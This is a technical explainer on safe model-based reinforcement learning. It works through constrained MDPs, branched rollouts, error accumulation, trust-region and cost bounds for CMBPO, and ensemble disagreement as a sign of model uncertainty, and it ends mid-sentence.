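# Safe policy optimisation with a learned model: adapting data mix and rollout length to model uncertainty

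## Why does error in a learned model make policy updates unsafe?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot's controller, learns by trial and error. At each time step, the agent observes a state (for a walking robot, the positions and velocities of its joints), chooses an action (the torques on its motors) and receives a reward, a number that scores the step. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions, usually a neural network that assigns probabilities to the possible actions in each state. A policy's return is the total reward it collects on average. The agent learns through a long series of policy updates, each of which changes the policy in a way that should raise its return.

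Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error, which takes many trials, and on a physical machine some of the errors do damage. Model-based reinforcement learning reduces the number of real trials by learning a dynamics model, which predicts the next state from the current state and action, and training the policy on simulated as well as real experience. Safe reinforcement learning sets a limit on the damage. The two are hard to combine because a learned model is never exact, so a policy update that stays within the limit in the model may exceed it in the real environment. *Safe Continuous Control with Constrained Model-Based Policy Optimization* (Zanger, Daaboul and Zöllner, 2021) proposed CMBPO, a method that relies less on the dynamics model when its predictions look uncertain.

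### A limit on expected cost

The usual formal setting is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on the earlier history. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, build it from a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities $P(s' \mid s,a)$ of moving to each next state, a reward function $r$, one or more cost functions $c$ and a discount factor $\gamma$. A cost marks what the designer wants to avoid; it could be 1 whenever the robot touches a wall and 0 otherwise. Every policy $\pi$ then has a return and a cost return:

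$$J(\pi)=\mathbb E_\pi\big[r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2r_2+\dots\big],\qquad J_c(\pi)=\mathbb E_\pi\big[c_0+\gamma c_1+\gamma^2c_2+\dots\big].$$

Here $r_t$ and $c_t$ are the reward and the cost at step $t$. The symbol $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the average over all trajectories (sequences of states and actions) that the policy can produce, and a $\gamma$ slightly below 1 makes later steps count for less. The task is to find the policy with the highest $J(\pi)$ among those with $J_c(\pi)\le d$, where $d$ is the cost limit. For tasks with a fixed number of steps, an undiscounted sum is enough, and *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses one.

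The constraint limits the average cost over runs. A policy that has zero cost in nine runs and a cost of 100 in the tenth has an expected cost of 10, so it satisfies a limit of 10. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) describes the guarantee as statistical because individual violations remain possible. A stricter constraint keeps the cost below a threshold at every step, which suits torque limits on a robot arm, where one breach may ruin the hardware. Kushwaha and colleagues note that such hard constraints are difficult to learn and often need an external safety filter, which replaces a dangerous action with a nearby safe one. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) mentions a milder option, which is to replace the mean with a risk measure such as conditional value at risk, the average cost over the worst few per cent of runs. CMBPO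 constrains the mean, so it treats a policy as safe if its average cost is within the limit.

Both returns are defined under the environment's true dynamics, as *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) specifies in its problem statement, but those dynamics are unknown. Any check of $J_c(\pi)\le d$ therefore relies on an estimate, either from real runs, which are expensive and possibly harmful, or from the dynamics model.

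### The training loop

CMBPO takes its way of generating simulated data from Model-Based Policy Optimization (MBPO), an algorithm without safety costs that Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, introduced. MBPO repeats five steps:

1. The agent acts in the environment under its current policy.
2. The program stores every observed transition (state, action, next state, reward) as a real sample.
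3. Once per 1,000 real steps, it refits the dynamics model to the stored real samples, choosing the parameters that make the observed outcomes most probable.
4. After each real step, it picks stored states at random and lets the current policy run from each of them for $k$ steps inside the dynamics model. These simulated trajectories are branched rollouts, and their transitions are model samples.
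5. It updates the policy on the model samples, 20 to 40 times per real step.

Branching matters because the benchmark tasks last 1,000 steps. A rollout from the starting position would have to be very long to reach the later parts of the task, but a rollout from a stored state can begin anywhere the agent has already been. The rollout horizon $k$ can therefore be short. It is one step on some tasks and grows to 15 or 25 steps during training on others.

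MBPO needs fewer real steps because its model supplies many more samples. It generates 400 rollouts per real step, so even with a horizon of one step the policy has 400 model samples to learn from for each real one. On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, MBPO performed as well after 300,000 real steps as soft actor-critic, the model-free algorithm inside it, did after 3 million. Janner and colleagues also ran soft actor-critic on a hopping task with similarly many updates per real step but no model samples. This sped up learning only marginally, so most of MBPO's gain came from the extra data. *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2026) reports that a small unicycle robot learned to race from 11 minutes of real interaction and substantially outperformed a conventional predictive controller.

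### How errors accumulate along a rollout

The first prediction in a branched rollout starts from a real state. The second starts from the first prediction, the third from the second, and any error in one becomes part of the input to the next. Song, Wang and Li (2026), in *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization*, give a bound on the result. If each single prediction is off by at most $\varepsilon$, the distance between the predicted and the true state after $k$ steps satisfies

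$$\|\hat s_{t+k}-s_{t+k}\|\le \varepsilon\,(1+L+L^2+\dots+L^{k-1}).$$

Here $L$ is the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics model, the largest factor by which one step of prediction can stretch the distance between two states. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) separates three cases. When $L$ is below 1, the accumulated error levels off; when $L$ is exactly 1, it grows at most in proportion to the number of steps; and when $L$ is above 1, the bound grows geometrically. For a per-step error of $\varepsilon=0.01$ over 25 steps, the accumulated error stays under 0.05 with $L=0.8$ and can reach 0.25 with $L=1$, while the bound is about 4.7 with $L=1.2$. A robot near a fall, or a foot about to strike an obstacle, falls under the third case because small differences in position lead to very different outcomes.

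These are worst cases, and real models can do better. On the hopping task, Janner and colleagues judged their model accurate enough for 200-step rollouts, but policies trained on those rollouts did worse than policies trained on shorter ones. Rollouts of 500 steps were too inaccurate for effective learning.

### Distances between predictions

Most dynamics models output a probability distribution over next states, so their error is a distance between two distributions. The total variation distance between $P$ and $Q$ is

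$$D_{TV}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\sum_x |P(x)-Q(x)|,$$

which equals the largest gap between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ give to any one event. It runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is

$$D_{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)},$$

the average surprise, beyond what is unavoidable, of someone who expects $Q$ while outcomes follow $P$. It has no upper limit, and swapping $P$ and $Q$ changes its value. For bell-shaped (Gaussian) predictions it has a closed formula, which makes it convenient in practice. Pinsker's inequality connects the two:

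$$D_{TV}(P,Q)\le\sqrt{D_{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)/2}.$$

An algorithm that keeps the KL divergence small also keeps the total variation distance small. Suppose a robot touches a wall with probability 0.15 in a given step, while the model predicts 0.08. The KL divergence from truth to model is about 0.027, so Pinsker's inequality gives an upper bound of 0.116 on the total variation distance, which is actually 0.07.

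Total variation distance also bounds the effect of model error on the cost return. Janner and colleagues prove that if the one-step distance between two processes averages at most $\delta$, their distributions over states differ by at most $t\delta$ after $t$ steps. With costs between 0 and 1, the expected cost at step $t$ can then be wrong by up to $t\delta$. Even for a very good model with $\delta=0.001$, these errors can add up to about 5 over 100 steps, which is half of a cost limit of 10.

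### Model exploitation

A dynamics model predicts too much contact with the wall in some situations and too little in others. For a policy fixed in advance, these errors might largely cancel, but a policy update searches for behaviour that scores well under the model. Behaviour is more likely to pass the check against the cost limit when the model underestimates its cost, so the search favours errors that can make unsafe behaviour look safe. Learning behaviour that scores well only because the dynamics model is wrong is called model exploitation. *RENEW* (2026) describes the policy as achieving "artificially high returns that do not transfer to the true environment".

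Policy updates also move the agent away from the states the model was trained on. Janner and colleagues trained a model on data from one policy, then measured its error as they optimised the policy further without retraining the model. The error rose as the policy diverged from the one that collected the data, but less steeply when the model had more training data.

Even a more accurate model can rank policies wrongly. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls two sets of dynamics exploitable if at least two policies rank in opposite order under them. For finite sets of states and actions, it proves that nearly every imperfect model is exploitable once the available policies include all slight variations of some policy. The exceptions are models that rank all policies exactly as the environment does, and degenerate cases in which every policy scores the same. Small reversals may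 be tolerable, so the paper also derives the longest horizon at which no reversal can exceed a given size. This guarantee weakens quickly. With rewards between 0 and 1, a discount factor of 0.99 and a largest one-step total variation distance of 0.001, it excludes only reversals larger than about 9, on a scale where the maximum return is 100.

That theorem shows that misleading pairs of policies exist, but not that training will find them. Some measurements are reassuring. Janner and colleagues found that a trained hopping policy's returns in the model were highly correlated with its returns in the environment, and that across their tasks the model tended to underestimate real returns. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found only small gaps between predicted and actual returns on a task of swinging up a two-link pendulum. Both attribute these results to short prediction horizons. But both compared rewards,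 and a model that predicts forward speed well can still miss an occasional collision. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) notes that a plan with no violations in the model may still be unsafe if the model omits the relevant event.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

A remedy needs some indication of where the dynamics model is likely to be wrong. A prediction can be uncertain for two reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the environment, such as gusts of wind. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data, as when the robot has never walked on a certain surface, and is the only one of the two that more data would remove. Aleatoric uncertainty need not make the cost estimate wrong, since an accurate model includes the gusts in its average, but high epistemic uncertainty means that the average itself may be wrong.

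A probabilistic ensemble represents both. It consists of several neural networks, seven in MBPO, each trained on its own random resampling of the data. Network $i$ predicts a Gaussian distribution with mean $\mu_i$ and covariance $\Sigma_i$, and the ensemble of $E$ networks predicts their mixture:

$$\hat p(s'\mid s,a)=\frac1E\sum_{i=1}^{E}\mathcal N\big(s';\,\mu_i(s,a),\Sigma_i(s,a)\big).$$

The spread $\Sigma_i$ within each network's prediction captures aleatoric uncertainty, while differences between the networks' predictions, called ensemble disagreement, reflect epistemic uncertainty. Where data is plentiful, the networks have learned from similar evidence, so their predictions should be similar. Disagreement is only a proxy for error, and Frauenknecht and colleagues rely on it under the assumption that the networks are flexible enough to represent the true dynamics.

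### An update that only looks safe

Suppose a robot has 100 steps to cross a room, each step in contact with a wall costs 1, and the cost limit is 10. The robot has walked slowly so far, so its dynamics model was trained on few fast turns. A proposed update raises the reward by making the robot run and cut close to corners. The model predicts a contact probability of 0.08 per step under the new policy, but the true probability is 0.15. The predicted cost is $100\times0.08=8$, below the limit, so the program accepts the update. The new policy's expected cost in the environment is $100\times0.15=15$, which is 50% above the limit.

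In this example, a constant error of 0.07 is enough for an unsafe update to be accepted, even though no error accumulates from step to step, because the predicted and true probabilities are on opposite sides of the highest acceptable probability, 0.10. An error of the same size would have done no harm if the model had predicted 0.02 and the true probability were 0.09, since both are below the limit. *Towards Safe World Models* uses the term "decision-critical" only for errors that change such a decision. If the model had instead predicted 0.15 when the true probability was 0.08, the error would have blocked a safe update and left the robot somewhat slower than it could have been.

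Real samples will eventually correct the model, but only after the robot has hit the wall more often than it should. If contacts are independent from step to step, about one run in ten under the new policy still ends with 10 contacts or fewer, so a single run may not reveal the problem.

When the model's average uncertainty would otherwise exceed a limit, CMBPO's adaptive resampling raises the mixing ratio $\alpha$, the share of real samples in the data for a policy update. CMBPO also has a cumulative uncertainty limit, which ends each rollout once the uncertainty summed over its steps reaches a cap.

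## When can an update be called safe if the evidence comes from a model?

"Safe" has two common meanings in this literature: the new policy's cost return stays at or below the cost limit $d$, or the new policy does no worse than a baseline, usually the policy already in use. An update can meet one definition and fail the other. If a robot's expected contacts with the wall rise from 3 to 9 per run under a limit of 10, the update respects the limit but is worse than the baseline on cost. If they fall from 20 to 18, the update improves on the baseline but still exceeds the limit. CMBPO is designed to meet the limit, but it also draws on the baseline approach, since its theory bounds the change from the current policy.

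### No worse than a baseline

Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, consider a company or hospital that has data from its current strategy (the baseline) and a simulator built from that data. They call a policy safe if its return in the true environment is guaranteed to be at least as high as the baseline's. They assume a known error function that bounds the distance between predicted and true next-state probabilities for every state and action. Many environments fit within these bounds, including the true one, so the policy that scores best in the simulator is not guaranteed to match the baseline in the true environment.

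A standard test compares the lowest return the new policy could have in any of these environments with the highest return the baseline could have. This is very conservative. Suppose the baseline's return lies between 10 and 20, depending on which environment is the true one, and the new policy earns exactly 1 more in each of them. The test compares 11 with 20 and rejects the new policy. It would reject the baseline too, since 10 is less than 20. Petrik and colleagues instead compare both policies in the same environment and choose the policy whose worst-case advantage is largest:

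$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{P\in\Xi}\ \big[J(\pi;P)-J(\pi_B;P)\big].$$

Here $\Xi$ is the set of consistent environments, $\pi_B$ is the baseline and $J(\pi;P)$ is the return of $\pi$ under dynamics $P$. The baseline scores zero, so a safe solution always exists. The solution can depart from the baseline where the model is accurate and follow it elsewhere. The problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves it efficiently in general. The paper's approximation assumes that the model is exact for the baseline's actions, which is reasonable when the data came from running the baseline.

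*Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2020) defines an update as safe if, with confidence $1-\delta'$, the new policy's true return is at most $\zeta$ below the baseline's. It builds on SPIBB, an algorithm that copies the baseline's probability for an action wherever the data contain fewer than a set number of examples of that action in that state. A high threshold leaves the policy almost unchanged, and a low one allows more improvement with a weaker guarantee. But counting works only if states recur, and a walking robot's joint positions and velocities never repeat exactly. Methods for continuous control therefore usually limit how far the policy moves in one update to stay close to what the data support.

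### Predicting the cost of a policy that has not run

The theory of such restrictions starts from the advantage function. The value $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected discounted reward that policy $\pi$ collects from state $s$ onwards. The advantage $A^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected gain from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ afterwards, compared with following $\pi$ from the start. If costs replace rewards, a positive advantage means extra cost. By definition, the advantage averages to zero over actions drawn from $\pi$.

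Kakade and Langford proved in 2002 that advantages measured for the old policy determine the return of any new one:

$$J(\pi')-J(\pi)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho^{\pi'},\,a\sim\pi'}\big[A^{\pi}(s,a)\big].$$

The distribution $\rho^{\pi'}$ gives the share of time, discounted by $\gamma$, that the new policy spends in each state. With $\gamma=0.97$, the factor in front is about 33, so if each of the new policy's actions adds 0.03 to the expected future cost, the cost return rises by 1.

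This identity is exact, but nobody can evaluate it before the new policy has run, because $\rho^{\pi'}$ is unknown. Algorithms therefore substitute $\rho^{\pi}$, the states that the current policy visits. The substitute is called a surrogate. It agrees with the true change for very small updates and becomes less reliable as the new policy reaches different states. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, bounded the error. If $\varepsilon_\pi$ is the largest total variation distance between the old and new action probabilities in any state, and $A_{\max}$ the largest absolute advantage, then

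$$J(\pi')\ \ge\ J(\pi)+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho^{\pi},\,a\sim\pi'}\big[A^\pi(s,a)\big]-\frac{4\gamma A_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\varepsilon_\pi^2 .$$

Maximising the right-hand side never lowers the return if the advantages are known exactly. The penalty grows quadratically with the size of the update, while the surrogate grows roughly linearly, so a small enough step in a direction that increases the surrogate also increases the return.

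Schulman and colleagues found that the penalty would make the steps very small in practice. Their algorithm, TRPO, drops the penalty and maximises the surrogate within a trust region, the set of policies whose KL divergence from the current one stays below a limit. Limiting the divergence at every state would create too many constraints to solve, so TRPO limits the average over visited states, which performed similarly to the per-state limit in their experiments. The 2015 bound remains a common starting point. *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026), for example, builds on it to analyse algorithms that train language models.

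### Adding the cost limit

Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, extended the argument to costs. Their algorithm, CPO, chooses each new policy by solving

$$\max_{\pi'}\ \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho^{\pi},a\sim\pi'}\big[A^{\pi}(s,a)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi)+\frac{\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho^{\pi},a\sim\pi'}\big[A_c^{\pi}(s,a)\big]}{1-\gamma}\le d,\qquad \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho^\pi}\big[D_{KL}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi)\big]\le d_\pi .$$

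The cost constraint adds the predicted change in cost to the current cost return and compares the sum with the limit. A version with a penalty for policy change inside this constraint would guarantee that every update is safe, but Achiam and colleagues replaced the penalty with a trust region for the same reason as in TRPO. This leaves a weaker guarantee, a ceiling on how far an accepted policy can exceed the limit:

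$$J_c(\pi')\le d+\frac{\sqrt{2d_\pi}\,\gamma\,\varepsilon_c}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Here $\varepsilon_c$ is the largest absolute value, over all states, of the average cost advantage under the new policy. With $\gamma=0.97$, $d_\pi=0.01$ and a modest $\varepsilon_c$ of 0.1, the permitted excess is about 15, which exceeds a cost limit of 10.

To solve the problem for a neural network, CPO approximates the objective and the cost as linear functions of the network's parameters and the KL divergence as a quadratic one. It then shortens the proposed step until the sampled estimates satisfy the original constraints. If no step within the trust region would bring the policy under the limit, CPO ignores reward and takes a step that only reduces cost. Achiam and colleagues also used a learned model to estimate the probability of entering an unsafe state soon, and added that probability to each cost as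 a margin. On simulated tasks with a point mass, a four-legged robot and a humanoid, CPO approximately enforced the limits throughout training. Costs stayed near the limit even without the margin, and adding it almost completely made up for the approximation errors.

Lagrangian methods are simpler. They subtract the cost advantage, multiplied by a weight $\lambda$, from the reward advantage and train on the result. After each update they adjust the weight:

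$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\ \lambda+\eta\,(J_c(\pi)-d)\big),$$

where $\eta$ is a step size. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes $\lambda$ as a learned price of violating the constraint, which rises while cost exceeds the limit and can fall once the policy is safe. The price reacts only after the cost has changed. In one of Achiam and colleagues' experiments, a Lagrangian method roughly respected the limit until the four-legged robot learned to run, and cost then rose faster than the price could follow. Starting with a very high price kept a simpler robot within its limit but could substantially reduce its reward. The method promises a safe policy only at convergence, while CPO computes its multipliers afresh at every update in order to enforce the limit each time.

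The delay also makes cost oscillate around the limit. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this a broadly recognised problem even for methods with a single multiplier, and adds a quadratic penalty that responds immediately to a violation. PID Lagrangian methods set the multiplier using the current violation and its rate of change as well as the accumulated total. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses a controller that estimates and compensates for disturbances, and shows that the classic and PID rules are special cases of it. These changes make training more stable, but they do not certify that an individual update is safe before it runs.

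### The bound with a learned model

TRPO and CPO estimate advantages from real runs of the current policy. CMBPO wants to estimate them from model samples, so its bound has to cover errors in the dynamics model as well as changes in the policy. Zanger and colleagues call the result Boundary 4.1. It holds for rewards and costs alike, and for costs it reads

$$\left|\,J_c(\pi')-J_c(\pi)-\frac{L}{1-\gamma}\,\right|\le\frac{4\delta\varepsilon}{1-\gamma},\qquad \varepsilon=\varepsilon_\pi\varepsilon_m+\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\big(\varepsilon_\pi^2+2\varepsilon_\pi\varepsilon_m\big).$$

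The prediction $L$ is CPO's surrogate computed inside the model:

$$L=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho_m^{\pi},\,a\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi'(a\mid s)}{\pi(a\mid s)}\,A_m^{\pi}(s,a)\right].$$

The subscript $m$ marks quantities under the model's dynamics. The ratio reweights actions drawn from the old policy so that they count as often as the new policy would choose them. Three quantities control the error:

- $\varepsilon_\pi$ is the largest total variation distance between the two policies' action probabilities in any state.
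- $\varepsilon_m$ is the largest total variation distance between the true and the predicted next-state distributions for any state and action.
- $\delta$ is the largest absolute value of $c(s,a,s')+\gamma V_m(s')-V_m(s)$, where $V_m(s)$ is the model's forecast of discounted future cost from state $s$ under the old policy. This expression is the surprise in one transition: the cost just paid plus the new forecast, minus the old forecast. (The published statement of the bound omits the $\gamma$, but the proof includes it.)

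The derivation has five steps.

1. **Write each cost return as a forecast plus surprises.** A policy's true cost return equals the model's forecast at the starting state plus the discounted sum of surprises on the way, because the intermediate forecasts cancel. Both policies start from the same states, so the initial forecast cancels when one cost return is subtracted from the other. Let $g_\pi(s)$ be the average surprise in state $s$ when $\pi$ chooses the action and the real environment supplies the next state. Then

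$$(1-\gamma)\big[J_c(\pi')-J_c(\pi)\big]=\mathbb{E}_{\rho^{\pi'}}[g_{\pi'}]-\mathbb{E}_{\rho^{\pi}}[g_{\pi}].$$

2. **Bring in the states that the model can generate.** Adding and subtracting the same terms splits the right-hand side into

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\rho_m^{\pi}}[g_{\pi'}-g_\pi]}_{X}+\underbrace{\big(\mathbb{E}_{\rho^{\pi'}}-\mathbb{E}_{\rho_m^{\pi}}\big)[g_{\pi'}-g_\pi]}_{Y}+\underbrace{\big(\mathbb{E}_{\rho^{\pi'}}-\mathbb{E}_{\rho^{\pi}}\big)[g_\pi]}_{Z}.$$

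3. **Turn $X$ into the prediction.** With next states from the model in place of real ones, the average surprise after an action is the model's advantage $A_m^\pi$, and $X$ becomes $L$. The replacement changes the surprise after each action by at most $2\delta\varepsilon_m$. The action probabilities differ by at most $2\varepsilon_\pi$ in total, so the error is at most $4\delta\varepsilon_\pi\varepsilon_m$.

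4. **Bound $Y$.** This term compares states that the new policy visits in the environment with states that the old policy visits in the model. Summed over all states, the two distributions differ by at most $\frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}(\varepsilon_\pi+\varepsilon_m)$, since each step adds a little policy change and a little model error. The difference $g_{\pi'}-g_\pi$ is at most $2\delta\varepsilon_\pi$. Multiplying gives $\frac{4\gamma\delta}{1-\gamma}(\varepsilon_\pi^2+\varepsilon_\pi\varepsilon_m)$.

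5. **Bound $Z$.** Both distributions now come from the real environment and differ by at most $\frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\varepsilon_\pi$. The old policy's average surprise would be exactly zero if the model were right, so it is at most $2\delta\varepsilon_m$. The product is $\frac{4\gamma\delta}{1-\gamma}\varepsilon_\pi\varepsilon_m$.

Adding the three errors and dividing by $1-\gamma$ gives the bound.

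Every part of the penalty contains $\varepsilon_\pi$, so the penalty is zero when the policy does not change, however poor the model is. This is correct, since the same policy in the same environment has the same cost return. The bound has this property because it compares two policies in one environment, a comparison that Petrik and colleagues also make.

Janner and colleagues had derived a different kind of bound for MBPO, which relates a policy's return in the model to its return in the environment. With rewards of magnitude at most 1, $\gamma=0.97$ and an average one-step model error of 0.05, the penalty in their bound is about 108 even if the policy hasn't changed. They describe their analysis as overly pessimistic.

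### Testing the bound with numbers

For a current policy whose cost return is known, Boundary 4.1 gives a safety test. The new policy is certain to respect the limit if

$$J_c(\pi)+\frac{L}{1-\gamma}+\frac{4\delta\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}\ \le\ d .$$

Here $J_c(\pi)$ is the true cost return of the current policy. The model supplies only the predicted change, so the test still needs real runs to estimate $J_c(\pi)$.

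CMBPO's settings give an idea of the size of the penalty. In all three of its tasks the discount factor for costs is 0.97, the cost limit is 10 and the target KL divergence between successive policies is 0.01. By Pinsker's inequality, that divergence corresponds to a total variation distance of at most 0.07. Suppose that this holds in every state, that the model's error is never above 0.05, and that $\delta=1$. Then

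$$\varepsilon=0.07\times0.05+\frac{0.97}{0.03}\,\big(0.07^2+2\times0.07\times0.05\big)\approx0.388,\qquad \frac{4\times1\times0.388}{0.03}\approx52 .$$

The penalty is five times the cost limit. When each step costs 0 or 1, a discounted cost return cannot exceed $1/(1-0.97)\approx33$, so the guaranteed upper bound on the new policy's cost return is higher than any policy could reach. Setting $\delta=1$ is also generous, because one transition from a harmless state to one with constant violations can change the forecast by much more.

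Better models would not be enough, because even with a perfect model ($\varepsilon_m=0$), $\varepsilon$ reduces to $\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\varepsilon_\pi^2$, which is still about 21. This expression has the same form as the 2015 trust-region penalty, with $\delta$ in place of the largest advantage.

Smaller updates reduce the penalty, but by a smaller proportion when the model has errors. This is because the terms containing $\varepsilon_m$ shrink in proportion to the step, while the purely policy-related term shrinks with its square. Suppose the current cost return is 8 and the model predicts no change, which leaves 2 for the penalty. With a perfect model, $\varepsilon_\pi$ could be at most about 0.022, roughly a third of the 0.07 above. With a model error of 0.05, it could be at most about 0.0044, a sixteenth of 0.07.

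This has an awkward consequence for the baseline meaning of safety. The predicted improvement $L/(1-\gamma)$ also shrinks in proportion to the step, and it can never exceed $2\delta\varepsilon_\pi/(1-\gamma)$. Comparing this with the terms in $\varepsilon_m$ shows that the bound can certify an improvement only if

$$\varepsilon_m<\frac{1-\gamma}{2(1+\gamma)},$$

which is about 0.0076 for $\gamma=0.97$ and 0.0025 for the discount of 0.99 that CMBPO applies to rewards. With a worst-case model error of 0.05, no update of any size passes as better than the baseline. A cost limit is easier to certify because the current policy may have room to spare, and a sufficiently small step uses up only part of it.

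Applied literally, the test would have rejected the robot's plan to run and cut close to corners, but it would also reject almost every useful update. The bound is still useful because it shows that model error does the most harm when the policy also changes a lot, and that both do more harm as the discount factor approaches 1.

### From the bound to CMBPO

Zanger and colleagues acknowledge that the literal bound is intractable. Their practical algorithm solves

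$$\begin{aligned}\max_{\pi'}\ L\quad\text{subject to}\quad &\mathbb{E}_{\rho_m^\pi}\big[D_{KL}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi)\big]\le d_\pi,\\ &J_c(\pi)+\frac{L_c}{1-\gamma}\le d,\\ &\mathbb{E}_{\rho_m^\pi,\pi}\big[D_{KL}(P\,\|\,P_m)\big]\le d_m .\end{aligned}$$

$L$ now stands for the prediction for reward and $L_c$ for the same prediction for cost. The first two constraints are CPO's, with model quantities in place of real ones, and CMBPO uses CPO to solve for the new policy. The constraint on model error is new. It limits the existing model's error on data from the current policy, which the choice of $\pi'$ cannot change, so CMBPO enforces it by mixing in real samples.

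Boundary 4.1 depends on the largest policy change and the largest model error anywhere, whereas CMBPO limits the average KL divergence over states that the current policy visits in the model. Replacing total variation with KL is harmless by itself because of Pinsker's inequality. Averaging is partly defensible, because in the proof the shift between the two state distributions in $Y$ depends only on average divergences. But the factors multiplied by that shift still depend on maxima, so averaging loses protection in rarely visited states. For example, a policy update with a KL divergence of 1 in 1% of visited states and 0 elsewhere meets an average limit of 0.01, although its total variation distance in those states could be as high as 0.7.

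*Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) gives an example of an unsafe update caused by a model error. One action leads to a region where every reward is negative, but the current policy almost never takes that action. The region therefore has almost no effect on the model's average training error, and the model can wrongly predict a reward of 20 there. The best policy in the model then always takes the action, and in the real environment it does worse than the current policy.

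Delgrange and colleagues limit the ratio $\pi'(a\mid s)/\pi(a\mid s)$ in every state to between $2-C$ and $C$, for some $C$ between 1 and 2. With $C=1.14$, the total variation distance stays within 0.07 in every state, and an action with a probability of 1% can rise to at most 1.14% in one update. They prove that, with finite sets of states and actions and exact advantages, such updates never lower the return and converge to the best policy. Another theorem covers updates made inside a learned model if the model's prediction losses are small. These guarantees concern return relative to the previous policy, so they would not by themselves enforce a cost limit.

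**Separate limits replace the joint penalty.** The safety test adds $4\delta\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ to the predicted cost return before comparing it with the limit. CMBPO removes this term and limits policy change and model error separately. An update with a predicted cost return of 10 then passes under a limit of 10, with no allowance for error, so acceptance no longer guarantees that the policy is safe. Even if both separate limits held in every state, they would only bound how far the true cost return could exceed its limit, as in CPO. With the numbers above, that bound is 52.

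**The samples come from a different distribution.** The bound assumes rollouts that begin where the task begins and draw each next state from the model's full predicted distribution. CMBPO uses branched rollouts, whose starting states come from trajectories of many past policies. To reduce the mismatch, it favours past policies similar to the current one by choosing each trajectory with probability proportional to $\exp(-\beta\,\overline{D}_{KL})$, where $\overline{D}_{KL}$ is the average divergence of the current policy from the older one and $\beta=2$. It also uses the mean prediction of a randomly chosen network instead of sampling from that network's distribution, which Zanger and colleagues found more stable when the predicted quantities are not normally distributed. $L$ and $L_c$ are therefore not exactly the quantities in the theorem. Omitting the predicted randomness could also hide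 rare costly outcomes. For example, if a typical step ends just short of a wall and one in twenty ends against it, the mean prediction may show no contact.

The divergence $D_{KL}(P\,\|\,P_m)$ depends on the true dynamics $P$, which are unknown, so CMBPO substitutes ensemble disagreement, the average KL divergence between the predictions of its seven networks. Other guarantees rest on an explicit assumption about the true error. Petrik and colleagues assume an error function that caps it everywhere. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* bounds the effect of model error by the model's predicted uncertainty, provided that the true dynamics lie within a known multiple of that uncertainty. CMBPO has no such condition, so its limit on disagreement does not bound the networks' error. If all seven networks underestimate how far the robot slides on a fast turn by the same amount, they agree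 with one another and the update passes.

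## How can a learned model signal where it is wrong?

Model error matters most in situations the agent has not yet tried, where there are no real outcomes to compare with the predictions. Disagreement among an ensemble of networks is a useful substitute for measured error only if the networks' predictions differ where they are wrong.

### How the networks come to differ

Each of CMBPO's seven networks predicts a mean and a variance for every dimension of the change in state. The networks have the same size and task, so any difference between them comes from chance. Zanger and colleagues start each network from different random weights and shuffle its training batches independently. MBPO's resampling adds to the differences. From $n$ real samples, the program draws $n$ with replacement for each network, so some samples appear several times and others not at all. When $n$ is large, a given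 sample is missing from about 37% of the resampled datasets, so on average four or five of the seven networks train on it.

Training makes an ensemble's predictions similar near the data, but the loss doesn't constrain them anywhere else. If a robot has only walked slowly, two networks can fit all its slow turns equally well and still predict different slides on a fast turn. Separately trained networks tend to differ in this way, but nothing guarantees it. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), which concerns networks that replace engineering simulations, points out that an ensemble never explicitly compares a new input with the training inputs. Each application therefore needs a check of whether the predictions diverge on unfamiliar inputs.

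Resampling can also lose its effect over time. Vuong and Tran (2019), in *Uncertainty-aware Model-based Policy Optimization*, note that many programs draw new datasets at every round of training, so each network eventually trains on every sample. Their method keeps the networks' datasets different throughout training by deciding only once, when a sample arrives, how many copies each network receives. It draws the number from a Poisson distribution with mean 1, which closely matches resampling from a large dataset.

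### Three measures of disagreement

CMBPO compares every network's predicted distribution $P_i$ with every other network's and averages the KL divergences:

$$u_{KL}(s,a)=\frac{1}{E(E-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{E}\sum_{j\ne i}D_{KL}(P_i\,\|\,P_j).$$

For two one-dimensional Gaussians with means $\mu_1,\mu_2$ and standard deviations $\sigma_1,\sigma_2$,

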